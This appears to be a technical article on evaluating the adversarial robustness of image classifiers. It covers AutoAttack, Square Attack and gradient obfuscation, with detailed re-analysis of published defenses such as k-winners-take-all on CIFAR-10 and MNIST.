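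Researchers sometimes change the settings to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, tests a quarter of the images and cuts attack steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, enough to reorder closely ranked models.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as a minimal test, and explicitly not as "the ultimate adversarial attack".

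### Standard, plus and rand

AutoAttack's code offers three ready-made versions:

| Version | Attacks |
|---|---|
| standard | APGD with cross-entropy (one run), targeted APGD with DLR (nine targets), targeted FAB (nine targets), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |
| plus | The same four, with five runs of APGD with cross-entropy instead of one, and five runs each of untargeted APGD with DLR and untargeted FAB |
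| rand | APGD with cross-entropy and untargeted APGD with DLR (one run each), averaging 20 gradients at every step |

"AutoAttack" without further detail normally means the standard version. In August 2020, Croce and Hein replaced its untargeted forms of DLR and FAB with targeted ones to make the test faster, more accurate and practical for datasets with many classes. Scores from earlier in 2020 may therefore come from a different set of attacks.

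The rand version is for defenses that behave randomly at test time. It averages gradients over repeated runs, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. It omits FAB because FAB's adversarial examples lie almost on the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the right answer. It also omits Square Attack, although the 2020 study used it on most of its randomized defenses, accepting a change only if it helped on average over 20 queries. The two remaining attacks depend on gradients and can fail when a defense masks gradients. Adding Square Attack back may not be enough, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that black-box attacks can also be weak against randomized ensembles.

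In 2021, AutoAttack gained a version for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the changes to all colour values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier L1 forms of PGD were weaker than they needed to be. These attacks enforced the distance limit first and then clipped the colours to valid values, which put some allowed images out of reach. The L1 version of APGD enforces both constraints at once. Square Attack needed a similar fix, and its L1 version triples each proposed change before projecting it back into the allowed region. In tests on 12 CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 12, the L1 ensemble matched or beat the combined result of five other attacks on eight of the networks, using less than half their total budget.

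### What happened to 49 published models

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for L-infinity robustness and six for L2. For all but one, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 4 points, but the drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those.

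The exception was a model with a published accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack found 52.84%. Its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, a far more expensive test. (The introduction to the 2020 paper mentions two exceptions, apparently a remnant of an earlier version of the ensemble.)

Targeted APGD alone could produce much of this result. It gave lower accuracy than published for 45 of the 49 models, while Square Attack alone did so for 17. Most of the original evaluations had used PGD or a weaker attack, and a better loss and step-size rule were enough to improve on them.

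Some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models from published code. Small differences in accuracy may therefore not be due to the attacks, though these problems could not account for drops of 30 points. The study left out several defenses because their developers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code.

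## Which published defenses lost accuracy only to Square Attack

Square Attack was the strongest single attack on nine of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. Eight of the nine were MNIST networks, and the other was a CIFAR-10 network with a defense called k-winners-take-all. That defense is still the clearest published case of Square Attack finding adversarial examples that AutoAttack's gradient attacks missed.

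### The best score and the images nobody else broke

A claim that only Square Attack exposed a defense can mean either that it left a lower accuracy than any other single attack or that it worked on images where every gradient attack failed. Suppose two gradient attacks each fool a network on 10 of 100 images, with no image in common, and Square Attack fools it on 12 of those 20. Square Attack then leaves the lowest accuracy of the three, but removing it would not change the ensemble's accuracy. Conversely, an attack that fools the network on only one image still lowers the ensemble's accuracy if no other attack works on that image.

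Croce and Hein list the accuracy that each attack leaves on its own and the accuracy that all four leave together. Counting the images that only Square Attack broke would also require the accuracy that the three gradient attacks leave together, which they don't list. But the published numbers do give an upper limit. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the accuracies that the gradient attacks leave individually, G the accuracy they leave together, and A the accuracy that the whole ensemble leaves. The share of images that only Square Attack broke is G − A. Three attacks together can't do worse than the best of them, so G is at most the smallest of g₁, g₂ and g₃, and therefore

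G − A ≤ min(g₁, g₂, g₃) − A

On a test set of 10,000 images, a limit of one point means that Square Attack broke at most 100 images that every gradient attack missed. The true number is lower if another gradient attack broke some of the images that the best one missed.

On all six models trained for L2 robustness, targeted APGD left exactly the same accuracy as the ensemble, so Square Attack broke no image that targeted APGD had missed. On the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the best single attack was always a gradient attack, so the accuracy lost only to Square Attack can't exceed the small gap between that attack and the ensemble. On the five networks where this gap was more than half a point, Square Attack alone did far worse than targeted APGD, and much of the gap may come from FAB and targeted APGD succeeding on different images.

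### Eight MNIST networks

The limits are larger on MNIST. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at ε = 0.3, using the best of the three gradient attacks for each network:

| Training method | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | Ensemble | Limit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a learned attack generator | 93.6 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 5.6 |
| Fast adversarial training | 86.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 3.4 |
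| Control of neural level sets | 94.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 3.3 |
| MMA (margin maximization) | 94.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 2.1 |
| Interval bound propagation | 93.9 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 1.1 |
| Later certified training method | 94.9 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 93.6 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 0.8 |

The network in the top row comes from Jang and colleagues. Its exact accuracy is 93.56% under the best gradient attack and 87.99% under the ensemble, so at most 557 of the 10,000 test images fell to Square Attack alone. The true number could be near zero only if the three gradient attacks succeeded on largely different images, which is unlikely because they all follow the gradients of the same network.

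On all eight networks, adding the gradient attacks to Square Attack lowered accuracy by less than a further 0.2 points. On Jang and colleagues' network, Square Attack alone left accuracy at 88.00%, and the gradient attacks together broke only one image that it had missed.

Part of Square Attack's lead comes from how Croce and Hein chose the other attacks. On six of the eight networks, the untargeted version of APGD with the DLR loss was stronger than the targeted version in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein noticed this but kept the targeted version because it was better on the other datasets and Square Attack already covered MNIST. On Jang and colleagues' network, the untargeted version reduced accuracy to 92.15%. Including it in the ensemble would lower the limit from 5.6 points to about 4.2, assuming that it also broke almost nothing that Square Attack had missed. On Mądry and colleagues' network,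 the same calculation lowers the limit from 2.1 points to about 1.3.

Gradient attacks can also match Square Attack if they run for longer. The best published white-box attack on Mądry and colleagues' network leaves 88.13% accuracy, compared with 88.50% for the whole AutoAttack ensemble. Some of the images that only Square Attack broke, among AutoAttack's four attacks with fixed settings, may therefore be breakable by a longer gradient attack.

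For three of the eight networks, Square Attack was the only attack in AutoAttack that reduced robust accuracy below the published figure. The published figures were 93.88% for interval bound propagation, 92.59% for MMA and 89.62% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Square Attack reduced accuracy to about one point below each figure, while the three gradient attacks all left it above. The differences are small, but a test with only the gradient attacks would have seemed to confirm the published numbers.

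The network trained with the later certified method has a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, which helps show how much the extra search adds. The best gradient attack left robust accuracy at 94.88%, 1.56 points above that bound. The full ensemble closed more than half of this gap, almost entirely because of Square Attack.

Croce and Hein also report that Square Attack improved on the published evaluation for "9/9" MNIST models, but this count does not compare it with the other attacks. The ninth model, by Taghanaki and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 64.25%. Targeted APGD alone reduced this to 0.00%, and FAB reduced it to 0.01%, so there was no image that only Square Attack could break. APGD with cross-entropy left 30.50%, so a test with that loss alone would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness, but a better loss was enough to correct the error.

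### How k-winners-take-all breaks the gradient

On CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all is the only defense in the 2020 study for which Square Attack had the lowest single score. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed it as a small change to an ordinary network. Most networks pass the outputs of each layer through a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others alone. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

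φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

A layer with N outputs keeps the largest γN of them (rounded down), chosen across all channels and positions together. The designer sets the sparsity ratio γ, usually to 0.1 or 0.2.

This makes the network's output jump. Suppose that a layer produces the values 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, that k is 2, and that a neuron in the next layer subtracts the third value from the second. The function keeps 3.00 and 2.00, so the neuron receives 2.00. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.01, the function keeps it instead of the second, and the neuron receives −2.01. With ReLU, all four values would pass through, and the same change would only move the neuron's input from 0.01 to −0.01.

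While the set of winners in every layer stays the same, a k-winners-take-all network is a linear function of the image, and its gradient is exactly right. But the gradient doesn't describe the next region, where a different set of neurons is active. In a ReLU network, the linear pieces meet at their edges, so a gradient is usually still a fair guide a short distance away, whereas the pieces of a k-winners-take-all network are disconnected.

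Xiao and colleagues proved that these jumps are dense. In a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, a change to the input larger than a certain threshold almost certainly alters the set of winners, unless it only rescales the input. The threshold can be smaller for wider layers. Lowering γ makes each jump larger, but in their experiments both clean and robust accuracy dropped sharply once γ was well below 0.1.

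Training also needs gradients, but with respect to the network's weights instead of the image. Xiao and colleagues argue that the jumps interfere little with training. In a wide network, different training images activate mostly different neurons, so a small change to the weights alters the set of winners for only a few images at a time. The average loss over many images therefore changes fairly smoothly, and Xiao and colleagues had no difficulty training the networks.

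They openly designed the network so that its adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated". They also expected BPDA to fail, because they knew of no smooth approximation to their function, and an approximation would have to replace it in every layer, so errors would build up from layer to layer.

### The tests that missed the problem

Xiao and colleagues tested k-winners-take-all on CIFAR-10 with several gradient attacks. Under the strongest of these attacks, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 50.7% accuracy with k-winners-take-all and 43.6% with ReLU. With ordinary training, the figures were 13.1% and 0.0%. The improvement held for every training method they tried.

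They also looked for the warning sign that Athalye and colleagues had described, a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 73.4% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from another network, far more than it kept under the gradient attacks. The gradient attacks were stronger even than examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the target, so they concluded that the warning sign was absent.

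Apart from gradient attacks, Xiao and colleagues had used only transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if training starts from different random weights, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. Xiao and colleagues claimed about 50% robust accuracy, which such attacks can seldom disprove. An attack that queried the target network directly would have been a much better test. The gradient attacks were also short, with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts.

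### From 52.4% to 7.4%

Croce and Hein tested a different k-winners-take-all model, a DenseNet-121 that Xiao and colleagues had made available. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.28%, and its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. The table gives what was left under the L-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
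| Targeted APGD with DLR | 32.34% |
| Untargeted APGD with DLR, five runs | 31.27% |
| Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, ten restarts of 10,000 queries, on 500 images | 8.0% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |

Targeted APGD alone took the accuracy 20 points below the published figure, so this defense would have looked weak even without Square Attack. By the rule above, at most 13.84% of the test images fell to Square Attack alone. Croce and colleagues, who later examined the same model for RobustBench, report that Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, so the true share is between 10% and 13.84%. The gradient attacks broke 1.94% of the test images that Square Attack had missed, the difference between 20.44% and 18.50%.

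FAB found no adversarial examples. It estimates the decision boundary from the gradient, which here is valid only in a tiny region around the current image, so the estimate is probably far from the real boundary. APGD's large first steps each cross many of these regions, which may explain why it found some adversarial examples despite the unreliable gradient.

Each change that Square Attack tries reaches far beyond the region where the local gradient holds, so the scores reflect all the jumps along the way. The scores still fluctuate, and a run can keep a lucky change and then find nothing better nearby. More runs give more chances to start somewhere better. On this model, 30 restarts removed another 11 points of accuracy, about as much as the first run had removed beyond what the gradient attacks had.

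The standard ensemble measured 18.50% robust accuracy for a model whose true robust accuracy is at most 7.40%, even though the ensemble included the one attack that worked well. Croce and colleagues used this case to design a warning for RobustBench's users.

### An attack designed for k-winners-take-all

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, including k-winners-take-all. They attacked two of its ResNet-18 models with γ = 0.1 at ε = 8/255. They list the models' published accuracies as 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

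They began with ordinary PGD, but ran it for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly and did not rise reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. So they plotted the difference between the logit of the correct class and the next-highest logit along a random direction, for changes of at most 0.1% of the input. The curve alternated between roughly level stretches and abrupt jumps. The gradient at a point on a level stretch gives the slope there but no information about the jumps.

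Their solution was to look at a wider neighbourhood. At each step, they estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and moved the image accordingly. They drew the perturbations in pairs, adding each to the image and also subtracting it:

g(x) = 2/(σM) · Σ [ ∇ₓL(f(x + δ), y) + ∇ₓL(f(x − δ), y) ]

Here M is 20,000, σ is the standard deviation, L is the cross-entropy loss, and the sum runs over the pairs. The individual gradients point in erratic directions, but averaging them preserves the component they share. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0% for the model with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

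The formula describes a white-box attack, because it uses the network's own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues developed it after hypothesizing that a black-box attack would succeed by querying the network and estimating the gradient from differences in the loss. For a function with jumps, the two approaches differ because an average of gradients includes the slopes of the plateaus but leaves out the steps between them, while differences in the loss include both. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, accepts the published description as written and notes that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a query attack on k-winners-take-all but did not test one.

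If the attack ran as the formula describes, gradients averaged over a wide area were enough to break this defense, but the attack needed about two million gradient evaluations per image. The whole of AutoAttack takes fewer than 10,000 passes through the network, and 30 restarts of Square Attack at the standard length take 150,000 queries. A single run of Square Attack takes 5,000 queries, so it can give a first indication that something is wrong with far less computation.

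The 0.16% and the 7.40% come from different networks, so comparing them doesn't show that the averaging attack is stronger than Square Attack with restarts. The results do suggest that k-winners-take-all provides almost no real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that it makes adversarial training worse. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Stronger attacks would probably lower that number, but adversarial training with ReLU has held up too well for it to fall close to 0.16%.

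### What happens without Square Attack

The 2020 tables give only an upper limit on what Square Attack adds. Melis and colleagues measured this directly by running AutoAttack in sequence and recording the result after each attack, with 1,000 test images for each of their four CIFAR-10 networks. Their network with obfuscated gradients is a sparse ResNet-18, for which they cite Xiao and colleagues' paper on k-winners-take-all. It is therefore a second test of the defense that Croce and Hein tested on a DenseNet-121.

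The table gives their L-infinity results at 8/255, before and after Square Attack ran on the images that the other three attacks had failed to break. Queries are forward and backward passes per image, averaged over the test images:

| Network | Success rate | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 32.2% → 32.2% | 3,290 → 6,683 | 1,258 → 2,449 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 41.4% → 41.4% | 2,859 → 5,792 | 308 → 548 |
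| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 41.9% → 41.9% | 2,848 → 5,755 | 3,110 → 6,046 |
| ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all | 75.6% → 86.5% | 1,267 → 1,818 | 359 → 672 |

Square Attack doubled the number of queries and nearly doubled the running time on the three adversarially trained networks, but broke no additional images. Melis and colleagues repeated the experiment under an L2 limit and with different settings for random starting points and gradient averaging. Square Attack broke one additional image in total across the 24 comparisons on these networks.

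Out of 1,000 images, Square Attack broke 109 that the gradient attacks had missed on the k-winners-take-all network, and between 96 and 107 in the other three configurations. Croce and colleagues saw a similar gain of about 10 percentage points on the DenseNet-121, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular network.

The success rates look higher than attack success rates usually do because Melis and colleagues divide by all test images and count any image the network misclassifies before an attack as a success. Full AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all network with 13.5% robust accuracy, but the corresponding 86.5% success rate includes images the network got wrong without any attack. Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 with γ = 0.1 misclassified 21.1% of unaltered images, so ordinary errors may account for a sizeable part of the total. They don't affect the 10.9 points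 that Square Attack added, because they are included in the success rates both with and without it.

Square Attack uses the most queries on the most robust networks, where it is least likely to succeed, because it uses all 5,000 queries on every image it fails to break. Melis and colleagues recommend leaving it out for standard robust models, but doing so can overstate robustness if the network obfuscates its gradients. Without Square Attack, the DenseNet-121 would have scored close to 30% instead of 18.50%.

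*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists the accuracy of its strongest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models after each stage of AutoAttack, and Square Attack found no additional adversarial examples there either. Adding another gradient attack, which targets several wrong classes in turn, did not change the final accuracy.

### Candidates since 2020

Later examples are rare. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench in 2021, it had more than 120 evaluations, and k-winners-take-all was the only entry they had marked because Square Attack did markedly better than the gradient attacks. This is good evidence that the problem is uncommon among ordinary adversarially trained networks, but weaker evidence about defenses in general. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, and it excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop at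 test time, which are the designs most likely to mislead a gradient attack.

Some defenses lose accuracy to other attacks as well as Square Attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested GAIR-AT, a form of adversarial training that gives some training images more weight than others. GAIR-AT's accuracy held up under PGD and under APGD with cross-entropy, but fell considerably under APGD with DLR, FAB and Square Attack. Two of those three attacks use gradients, so a test without Square Attack would still have revealed the weakness. The paper's own method, ARoW, had similar accuracy under all the attacks.

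The networks in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* come closer to k-winners-take-all, although they are a deliberate demonstration and not a proposed defense. The researchers placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate. The combined network kept the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and was unusually resistant to APGD and FAB. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

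None of the usual causes of bad gradients was present. The front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection, which designers normally add to help gradients pass through. Yet the same recipe worked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with several kinds of classifier. Square Attack was partially effective against these networks, as was a version of PGD that estimates gradients from queries. A variant of BPDA broke them almost completely. As with k-winners-take-all, the black-box attack revealed the weakness but not its full extent, which an attacker who knew the design could expose with gradients.

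RobustBench excludes defenses with an optimization loop, so it leaves out some that adjust the image at test time. One of these is the anti-adversary defense. Before classifying an image, it takes the network's first guess at the label and adjusts the image to make the network more confident in that guess, which is meant to cancel an attacker's changes. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tested it with nine attacks, including AutoAttack on the defended network and several attacks transferred from the underlying network. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 51.00% with the defense and 51.01% without it, and the defense made each classification take eight times as long.

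That result combines all nine attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Square Attack. An attacker may not need Square Attack here. If they can use ordinary gradients to find an adversarial example for the underlying network, its first prediction is already wrong, and the defense then adjusts the image in favour of the wrong label.

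## What a Square Attack result says about gradient obfuscation

Researchers often run Square Attack to check for gradient obfuscation. They suspect that the gradients are misleading if a model's robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under a gradient attack, and they usually report that the gradients are sound if it is higher. Published results support the first inference far better than the second.

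### What the comparison can prove

Let W be the accuracy that a gradient attack leaves and S the accuracy that Square Attack leaves on the same images. Let a be the share of images that only Square Attack breaks, and b the share that only the gradient attack breaks. Images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, cancel out, so

W − S = a − b

If W is 50% and S is 45%, then a is at least 5%. That means the gradient attack missed adversarial examples on at least 5% of the images, though not necessarily because of the gradients.

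If W is 50% and S is 57%, then b is 7 points larger than a, but a could be zero or 20%. AutoAttack's last stage measures a directly, with the three gradient attacks together in place of one, so it can reveal a problem that two separate runs would miss. But it doesn't show that one gradient attack failed badly if another made up for it.

### When the loss fails but the gradients still work

That happened several times in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests. Square Attack left less accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy on seven of the 31 CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. One was k-winners-take-all. On the other six, targeted APGD with the DLR loss did better than Square Attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

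| Defense | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 47.99 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 40.22 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40 | 66.88 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang, one of two networks | 69.62 | 66.77 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 26.93 |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42 | 59.12 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 36.64 |
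| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 57.07 | 49.73 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 43.48 |

A researcher who ran only Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy would have reported that Square Attack alone exposed all six defenses. Adding APGD with DLR would have changed that finding for all six, because both the targeted version with nine targets and five runs of the untargeted version left less accuracy than Square Attack on every defense. Whether a defense fails "only under Square Attack" therefore depends heavily on which other attacks the researcher runs.

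The network from Atzmon and colleagues is the clearest case. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and APGD with cross-entropy broke fewer than 2% of the test images. To find out why, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD much more effective, so the problem was how the computer rounded the gradient of the loss. The logits' own gradients were good enough for APGD with the DLR loss and FAB to each find more adversarial examples than Square Attack's random search did.

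The loss may not fully explain the results for Zhang and Wang's Feature Scatter defense or Zhang and Xu's Adversarial Interpolation defense. Gomes measured how far the logit of the predicted class departs from a straight-line approximation at ε = 8/255. The average relative error was 2.0 for Feature Scatter and 3.0 for Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 0.09 to 0.69 for nine other published defenses, so the logits seem to curve sharply around the image. Targeted APGD left almost 12 points less accuracy than untargeted APGD on both networks, which is consistent with the gradients being usable but an attack having to try several directions.

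Square Attack's lead over APGD with cross-entropy is a poor guide to how much APGD with cross-entropy overestimates robust accuracy. On Wang and Zhang's network, the lead was only 2.9 points, but the overestimate was at least 42.7 points. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the lead was 31.7 points and the overestimate was at least 39.5 points.

### Why a weak Square Attack proves little

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Square Attack is weaker than a gradient attack. Croce and Hein tested 15 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 for which AutoAttack came within 5 points of the published accuracy. On these, Square Attack left between 4.3 and 8.9 points more accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy. Many researchers take this order as a sign of healthy gradients, but it also appeared on networks where something had gone badly wrong:

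| Defense | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
| Wang and Zhang, the other network | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
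| Pang and colleagues (2019), ε = 0.02 | 30.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 |

In the top two rows, Square Attack was 4.7 and 5.1 points weaker than APGD with cross-entropy, well within the normal range. Yet APGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by at least 22 and 29 points. The check gives opposite results for Wang and Zhang's two networks, even though they come from the same paper and have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images (92.80% and 92.82%).

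Mustafa and colleagues published a robust accuracy of 32.32%. A check with Square Attack would have made that figure look sound, because it would have left a slightly higher robust accuracy of 33.91%, even though targeted APGD left only 1.13%.

For Chan and colleagues' network, what Square Attack's result shows about gradient obfuscation depends on the gradient attack it is compared with. Square Attack was 13 points weaker than FAB, which is reassuring about the gradients. But FAB missed adversarial examples on at least 57.6% of the test images, since targeted APGD reduced robust accuracy to 0.53%. The gradients were good enough for targeted APGD but nearly useless to FAB, and this difference could not be seen from Square Attack's poor result.

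Square Attack did worst on the 2019 defense from Pang and colleagues, an ensemble of networks trained to be diverse. It left 88.55% accuracy on a model with no robust accuracy. Croce and Hein don't explain this. Square Attack usually breaks undefended networks quickly, so something about this model probably hinders random search too. When Square Attack fails, the network may be robust, or it may just be hard to attack by random search.

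Other gradient-free attacks can be even less sensitive to gradient obfuscation than Square Attack. On Feature Scatter, Square Attack left 5.3 points less accuracy than APGD with cross-entropy, a clear warning of obfuscation. Gomes found only half a point between SPSA and PGD on the same defense (67.0% and 67.5%), just as on Adversarial Interpolation. SPSA used 256 samples for each gradient estimate in that test. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) mostly used 16 for its SPSA check, on simpler image datasets. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the other types don't mask gradients. With so few samples, SPSA could easily lose to PGD whether or not the gradients were misleading.

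### Small leads on MNIST

A network can still be robust when Square Attack really does beat the gradient-based attacks. The MNIST network from Zhang and colleagues (2020) has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy was 0.91 points lower under Square Attack than under targeted APGD, so by the usual rule its gradients are suspect. But its accuracy under the full ensemble was 93.96%, just above the certified minimum, so the certificate guarantees almost all of the measured robustness.

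A lead this small may reflect how long each attack searched. But on this network, five runs of untargeted DLR closed only about an eighth of the gap between targeted APGD and Square Attack, compared with about two fifths on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The test is rough because the loss changed along with the number of runs, but it suggests that a few extra restarts don't always remove the lead.

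Limited search also doesn't convincingly explain Square Attack's larger leads on MNIST. Atzmon and colleagues also trained an MNIST network, on which Square Attack left accuracy 8.2 points lower than APGD with cross-entropy did. Switching APGD to targeted DLR closed 4.9 points of that gap, so much of the lead came from the same kind of loss failure as on CIFAR-10. The other 3.3 points remained, and five runs with untargeted DLR did no better than targeted DLR.

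On CIFAR-10, a Square Attack lead over gradient-based attacks is stronger evidence of gradient obfuscation. Square Attack normally trails them there by several points with the same budgets, so even a lead of 2 or 3 points is a large departure.

### How papers use the check

Most papers that use Square Attack as a sanity check run it on its own against every test image and compare the result with another attack's. Few report what it adds at the end of AutoAttack, as Melis and colleagues did.

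Some papers compare Square Attack alone with the whole of standard AutoAttack, which is a flawed comparison because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. Apart from random variation, a model's accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than its accuracy under the same Square Attack run alone. Square Attack will therefore nearly always look weaker, even when it accounts for most of the ensemble's success. A fair comparison is between Square Attack and the gradient attacks alone.

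*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* makes the flawed comparison for its own defense, which switches off neurons that matter little for the predicted class. One version kept 61.76% accuracy under Square Attack and 54.81% under AutoAttack, and the paper concludes that the gradients are useful. Its tables also report 55.59% accuracy under APGD alone, which is a better comparison. This is still lower than the accuracy under Square Attack, so this part of the paper's argument holds.

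The paper also reports gradient masking in CAAA, the anti-adversary defense. The researchers added CAAA to a ResNet-18 that Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, had trained with a mixture of simple and complex image changes. The table gives the accuracy left at 8/255:

| Attack | Without CAAA | With CAAA |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 52.50% | 75.51% |
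| APGD with averaged gradients | 52.95% | 76.64% |
| Square Attack alone | 59.23% | 78.51% |
| RayS | 59.94% | 60.14% |
| AutoAttack examples made on the undefended network | 52.50% | 52.51% |

The paper's text says Square Attack revealed the masking in CAAA and RayS revealed it in another defense, SODEF, but its figures show the reverse. Against CAAA, Square Attack was weaker than both APGD and AutoAttack, so the usual check would have missed the masking. RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class, lowered accuracy by 15 points more than AutoAttack did. Adversarial examples copied from the undefended network removed all of CAAA's apparent gain in robustness.

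RayS left almost the same accuracy with and without CAAA, which suggests that the defense hardly changes the network's decisions. It does change the scores, by raising the network's confidence in its top prediction. That would hinder Square Attack, which relies on drops in the correct class's score relative to the others, but not RayS. The same pattern appeared on the two other networks tested with CAAA. Giving AutoAttack more computation, with ten restarts for the gradient attacks and five for Square Attack, lowered accuracy only from 75.51% to 74.61%.

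Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used Square Attack to check a network built from coupled oscillators with random starting states. The network kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under the rand version of AutoAttack. The comparison is fair because the rand version contains only APGD, which uses gradients. Habibi and colleagues expect the gradient-based attack to lower accuracy more when gradients are informative, and call the opposite result a "canonical signature of gradient masking".

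But Habibi and colleagues' own transfer attack lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 left 70.59% accuracy, about 6 points below the AutoAttack figure. For a simpler version of the network, without the paper's self-supervised training, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as is normal, leaving 64.98% against 67.05% for the transfer attack. The extra training therefore raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 under the transfer attack. Part of the gain under AutoAttack may come from the attack failing rather than the network becoming more robust. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further, though they don't describe the transfer result as a sign of gradient masking.

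In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the researchers compared the attacks in AutoAttack individually. Square Attack was the weakest, which they took as evidence against obfuscated gradients. Running the attacks separately avoids the flaw of comparing Square Attack with an ensemble that contains it. But another experiment in the paper casts doubt on the conclusion. The defense is a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. The table shows what happened when the researchers switched it off in a trained ResNet-18:

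| Module | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| On | 57.01% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on raised accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack. At test time, the module did little except make PGD less successful. The trained network was still somewhat more robust than an ordinary one, which kept 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but most of that advantage remained with the module off.

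Similar accuracy under Square Attack and AutoAttack also calls for caution. *DIGN* (2026) reports 75.69% accuracy under Square Attack for a defense that adds random noise, close to its AutoAttack result, and treats the agreement as further support for the defense. But Square Attack is several points weaker on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, so a near tie could mean that the gradient attacks are underperforming, unless the network's accuracy on unaltered images is only slightly higher.

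### Checks that don't need Square Attack

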